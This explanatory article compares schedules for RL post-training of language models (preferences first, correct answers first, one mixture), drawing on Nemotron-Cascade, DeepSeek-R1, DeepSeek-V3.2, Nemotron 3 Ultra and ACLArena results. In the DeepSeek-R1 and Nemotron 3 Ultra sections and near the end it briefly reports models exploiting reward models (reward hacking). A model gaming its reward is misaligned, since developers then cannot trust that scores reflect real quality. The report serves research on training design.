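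In this example, the preference loss is x² and the maths loss is (x − 1)². Training on preferences alone moves x to 0. Training on maths afterwards moves it to 1, where the maths loss is 0 and the preference loss is 1, for a total of 1. The opposite order ends at x = 0 with the same total. Training on both together minimises the sum of the losses, which gives x = 0.5 and a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If both losses were lowest at the same value of x, training in either order would reach the same total as training on both together.

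A developer can also get the better total from separate stages by stopping the second one halfway, at x = 0.5. A penalty for moving away from the first stage's result has a similar effect. If the second stage minimises (x − 1)² + kx², it ends at x = 1/(1 + k), which is 0.5 when k is 1. The KL penalty in RLHF can have this effect when the reference model is the output of the previous stage.

Real models have billions of parameters, so training on one task may not change the parameters that matter for another. If the preference loss were x² and the maths loss were (y − 1)², training on one and then the other would reach x = 0, y = 1, where both losses are zero. But a model can forget even when one setting of its parameters satisfies both goals. Suppose the maths loss is (x + y − 1)² instead. Both losses are still zero at x = 0, y = 1, but training on preferences first might leave the model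 at x = 0, y = 0. Gradient descent on maths alone then raises x and y equally until both are 0.5, where the preference loss is 0.25. Training on both losses together would have reached x = 0, y = 1.

This example favours a mixture, but it leaves out the practical drawbacks of mixing. It also assumes that both losses measure exactly what the developer wants, which is doubtful for a reward model.

### Preferences first

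Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, make a detailed case for starting with preferences. At the chip company NVIDIA, they took models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on worked examples. They then applied reinforcement learning in five stages:

1. human preferences
2. precise instruction-following, such as keeping to a word limit
3. maths
4. competitive programming
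5. software repair

Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on 82,000 pairs of answers. More than half came from public collections of preference ratings. For some of the others, they created the bad answer by giving a strong model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt.

Preference training came first because it makes answers shorter and less repetitive. The model can then fit more useful reasoning within its length limit, and it needs fewer steps of maths training. Training general skills before specialised ones was also meant to keep the general training from overwriting the specialised skills.

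Separate stages are also simpler to run. Checking a maths answer is orders of magnitude faster than running code, so a maths-only stage doesn't have to wait for slow tests. Each stage can also have its own settings. Wang and colleagues limited answers to about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the preference stage. In maths training for the 8-billion-parameter model, they started with a limit of 24,000 and raised it to 40,000.

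The table shows how the 14-billion-parameter model's scores changed. ArenaHard uses another language model to judge answers to general questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After preferences | After instruction-following | After all five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (general questions) | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
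| IFEval (precise instructions) | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 34.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 43.1 |

Preference training produced 9.2 of the 11.5 points that the model gained in programming, although Wang and colleagues had removed competitive-programming prompts from that stage. Shorter answers probably explain much of that gain. When an answer ran past the length limit, the reward model usually gave the unfinished text a low score, so the model learned to finish sooner. This would also help in programming, because an unfinished program can't pass its tests. A length penalty might have produced part of the same gain, so these scores don't show that people's preferences themselves taught the model to program.

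Wang and colleagues also removed maths prompts from the preference stage because they trusted the answer checker more than the reward model. In an early experiment that kept these prompts, the AIME 2025 score fell by 2%. Preference training without maths prompts raised the AIME 2025 scores of their three models by only 0.7 to 3.5 points, so letting the reward model score maths answers could cancel much of the benefit.

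Preference training conflicted most clearly with following precise instructions. During this training, IFEval scores fell by 13.6 points in the 14-billion-parameter model and by more than 20 in the two smaller ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to training prompts that resembled those in IFEval and to a reward model that favoured qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. For example, someone may prefer a thorough summary even if it exceeds the word limit.

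The instruction-following stage created the opposite problem. Its checker gives full marks to a badly written summary as long as it is short enough. For the models that always reason at length before answering, Wang and colleagues therefore combined both rewards:

reward = 1 + σ(z) if the answer follows the instructions, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's reward-model score exceeds the group's average, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer that follows the instructions earns 1.5 if its score is average, 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above average, and 1.12 if it is two below. An answer that breaks the word limit earns nothing, however well written, so the model has to follow the instructions before better writing can increase its reward.

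So even this pipeline of separate stages optimises two rewards together where they conflict most. The model's ArenaHard score still fell by 2.9 points during that stage. By the end of all five stages, the model had lost 3.6 of the 16.2 points it had gained from preference training.

Wang and colleagues initially trained on maths and programming before preferences and instruction-following, but changed the order after finding that preference training was a better starting point for maths. They also tried instruction-following before preferences and report "much worse results", but give no scores with that claim. The stage-by-stage scores are stronger evidence that each stage is useful than that the order is right.

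### A different order three months later

In March 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, put instruction-following first after all. Their team included several members of the original one, but they used a different base model, better fine-tuning data and a wider range of tasks. They trained in this order:

1. precise instruction-following
2. science questions, tool use and structured output, mixed together
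3. distillation from earlier versions of the model
4. human preferences
5. long documents
6. competitive programming
7. software engineering

Yang and colleagues still found that instruction-following training could make answers less appealing to people. But their new preference training had a negligible effect on instruction-following, so it could come later and correct this. They no longer needed the combined reward in the instruction-following stage, so they didn't have to run a reward model there.

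Several changes may explain why preference training had become less harmful. The new stage lasted around 30 steps, down from around 800, and added a small KL penalty. The new reward model was also much larger and reasoned about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. In the example with x, a short second stage with a penalty stays closer to the first stage's result. Yang and colleagues changed too many things at once to show which change mattered.

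They conclude that the best order depends on the model's behaviour and is not "a universal constant". Their rule is to choose an order that limits interference and to mix tasks that don't harm one another. They mixed the three tasks in the second stage because all the scores they tracked held steady or improved, and because the answers took similar amounts of time to write and check. Training on long documents worked better alone because adding other tasks to that stage lowered unrelated scores.

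Choosing a good order reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it, so Yang and colleagues added distillation. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the signal is log 4, or about +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the signal is −1.39. Distillation gives the student a signal for every token, whereas a final reward scores only the whole answer.

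The teachers were earlier versions of the same model, each strong in a different area. The maths teacher was the version from before any reinforcement learning. Another teacher had received only preference training after fine-tuning. Distillation therefore brought preferences into the model before the designated preference-training stage.

In a test on hard ArenaHard prompts, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of preference training reached 80.7. The 52 steps don't include training the teacher on preferences, so distillation takes more compute than the comparison suggests. Still, the result shows that a developer can train a skill separately and then transfer it quickly to a model that has learned other things.

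### Correct answers first, preferences last

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then trained it with verifiable rewards on problems with checkable answers. They used the resulting model to produce material for another round of fine-tuning, which also included writing and other general tasks. A final stage of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with general requests.

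That last stage took 1,700 steps, but Guo and colleagues used preference rewards in only the final 400 because they had found that longer training against the reward model could lead to reward hacking, a form of over-optimisation. The answer checker was harder to exploit, so they could train against it for much longer. When one of the two rewards is less reliable, training on it only briefly is a simple way to limit the damage.

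DeepSeek-V3, another language model, chose between the answers used to train the helpfulness reward model, rather than people. It judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers chosen at random. Guo and colleagues averaged the judgements and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length, so that the reward model would not simply learn to give long answers higher scores. The reward therefore reflects "human preference" only loosely, because it measures how well an answer fits the judgements of a model that people hope will judge as they would.

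During the last stage, ArenaHard rose from 75.6 to 92.3, AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1 to 87.6, and the score on the 2024 AIME maths competition from 78.1 to 79.8. Adding preferences late brought large gains in general answers without an obvious loss in maths. However, the model was still training on checkable problems throughout the stage, so these results don't show that it would have kept its maths skills if it had trained on preferences alone. The ArenaHard gain may also overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs with the same prompt format that ArenaHard uses.

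Guo and colleagues measured a conflict between readability and correctness. Their model sometimes mixed languages while reasoning, so they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. They accepted the lower performance because people prefer readable reasoning. The result is a compromise, similar to the x = 0.5 reached by training on both losses.

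Other developers adopted a similar sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as examples. These companies may have chosen the sequence without testing another order.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains the sequence by saying that preference rewards are feasible only once the model has a solid foundation in reasoning. Guo and colleagues' warning about reward hacking is narrower than that explanation. Nemotron-Cascade is consistent with the paper's explanation, even though its reinforcement learning began with preferences and reasoning improved, because its models had already learned to reason during fine-tuning. Many of the worked examples used there came from a version of DeepSeek-R1. In both recipes, preference training began with a model that could already reason, so the order of training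 differs less than the stage names suggest.

### One mixture

By December 2025, DeepSeek no longer trained on reasoning alone before adding preferences. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that covers reasoning, tasks that use tools, and what DeepSeek calls human alignment. DeepSeek says that using one stage balances performance across these areas and avoids the forgetting that often occurs when developers train in several stages. This claim agrees with the two-loss example, but DeepSeek gives no experiment to support it.

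The model also learned a great deal before the mixed stage. DeepSeek first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in six areas, including maths, programming and search. It also produced training data for writing and general questions. The final model learned from the specialists' output and scored nearly as well as they did. The mixed stage then closed most of the remaining gap.

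In the mixed stage, a language model again took the place of human judges for general requests, scoring answers against a separate list of criteria for each prompt. For reasoning and tool use, the reward came mainly from rules that check the result, with additional terms for length and consistent language.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different areas worked best with different strengths of the KL penalty, and that maths sometimes did better with none. This counts against treating every task alike. A developer can give each kind of prompt its own penalty in a mixed stage, but then loses some of the simplicity of having one stage.

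*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a model released in June 2026. A single stage of its training covered some fifteen kinds of task, from maths and software engineering to chat and safety. Of the eleven benchmarks NVIDIA measured before and after this stage, ten improved, while the score on a set of olympiad maths problems slipped from 85.1 to 84.5. A broad mixture can therefore improve many skills at once, though NVIDIA didn't compare it with training on the same tasks in turn.

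NVIDIA found it increasingly difficult to balance different types of task as their number grew, because each type had too little influence on any update. Each update used 512 prompts, with 16 answers to each. If fifteen types of task shared the prompts equally, each would get only about 34.

It therefore trained more than ten specialised teachers and distilled their skills into the model over two rounds. One teacher learned general conversation through repeated rounds of RLHF. After each round, the developers looked for weaknesses and prepared new training data to fix them, so the feedback could partly follow the model's changing behaviour. They also built a larger reward model, because larger language models had become better at exploiting the weaknesses of smaller reward models.

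Distillation raised the score on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, from 44.5 to 54.0, and on IFBench, another test of precise instructions, from 78.4 to 81.7. Gains were much smaller on some reasoning tests. All the teachers took computing power too, so it is hard to say whether a longer mixed stage would have been a better use of it. The stage-by-stage scores include no general preference benchmark such as ArenaHard, so they don't show how much of the chat teacher's skill the final model kept.

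Even the specialised teacher for instruction-following and factual accuracy trained on more than one kind of reward. NVIDIA added preference data to keep it from becoming unhelpful while it learned to obey instructions and admit uncertainty. Wang and colleagues had combined rewards for much the same reason in Nemotron-Cascade.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

The case for separate stages depends on how much a model forgets from one stage to the next. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is less prone to forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed examples. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards the new examples even where its own answers were already good. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so useful behaviour from earlier stages keeps appearing and earning rewards. Many of the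 stages' goals also overlap. For instance, removing needless repetition helps with both conversation and maths.

This argument has a gap. During maths training, the model answers only maths problems, so it loses no reward if its advice about a difficult letter gets worse. It keeps its earlier behaviour only if that behaviour also helps with the new prompts or if the updates don't change it. Wang and colleagues accept that a model may still forget when the rewards conflict sharply and the prompts are similar, as happened with IFEval during their preference training.

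In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting directly in a different setting. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths, then on answering questions with a search tool, then on customer service for an online shop, and finally on following precise instructions. They used only reinforcement learning for maths and instruction-following. For search and customer service, they first fine-tuned the model on examples of how to use the tools.

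| Benchmark | After maths | After search | After customer service | After instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 25.8 | 23.3 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| Natural Questions (search) | 22.0 | 45.2 | 14.6 | 33.5 |
| τ³-bench retail (customer service) | 2.3 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 43.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 84.8 |

The model lost most of its maths and search skills during customer-service training. Fine-tuning may be partly responsible, since it typically changed the parameters three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. But the search stage also began with fine-tuning, and maths scores fell by only 2.5 points in that stage. How much a model forgets therefore seems to depend on the pair of tasks as well as the training method.

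The last stage, which used only reinforcement learning, supports Nemotron-Cascade's argument better. It lowered the customer-service score by just 4.4 points and more than doubled the search score without any search training. The earlier stage had apparently suppressed the model's search skill without erasing it, perhaps by changing how the model used its tools or presented its answers.

*ACLArena* tested several ways to recover what the model had lost. One was to train a separate expert for each task and fine-tune the final model on a mixture of the experts' answers. Maths recovered to 22.3 and search to 48.3, but customer service fell to 22.3 and instruction-following to 53.6, so mixing the tasks was not enough to protect them all. Distillation from the four earlier versions of the model gave a better balance, with scores of 21.3 for maths, 45.2 for search, 27.7 for customer service and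 84.6 for instruction-following.

The best overall result came from giving each task its own small set of extra parameters and leaving most of the model unchanged. Scores reached 32.9 for customer service and 49.7 for search, while maths and instruction-following stayed at about the level distillation had achieved. This resembles the example in which maths has its own number y, so learning maths can't disturb x. However, the system has to select the right set of parameters. That was easy in these tests because each task had its own recognisable tools and instructions, but one conversation can require several skills.

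These experiments measured forgetting in one order of training on one base model. They did not include a human-preference stage or a run that trained on all four tasks together with reinforcement learning. They show that a model trained on tasks in sequence can forget badly, but not whether training on a mixture would have worked better.

### Comparing the schedules at equal cost

A fair test would train three copies of the same fine-tuned model. The first could train on preferences for 500 updates and then on maths for 500, and the second could train on them in the reverse order. The third could train for 1,000 updates on batches split evenly between preferences and maths. All three would train on the same number of prompts of each kind, so differences in their final scores would come from the schedule.

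Training runs with the same number of updates can take different amounts of computing time, though. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, checking the programs from one update took about 427 seconds, even with 384 processor cores. If developers mix programming with chat and wait for every result before updating the model, the slow program checks also delay training on the chat prompts. NVIDIA reduced such delays in Nemotron 3 Ultra by having the model write new answers while other parts of the system processed earlier ones. A comparison should therefore count total computing time as well as updates, including the computing time for any teachers.

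The researchers would also have to tune each schedule with equal care, because a sequence can look bad if its second stage is too long, or a mixture if one task gets too few prompts. They should measure preferences by asking people, or at least with a judge that wasn't used in training. Otherwise, a schedule could appear to produce better answers because it led the language model to exploit the reward model more.

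Following precise instructions and satisfying general preferences would be a good pair for testing the schedules, because improving one lowered the other in Nemotron-Cascade. Testing only programming and general preferences might show little difference between the schedules, since preference training improved both.
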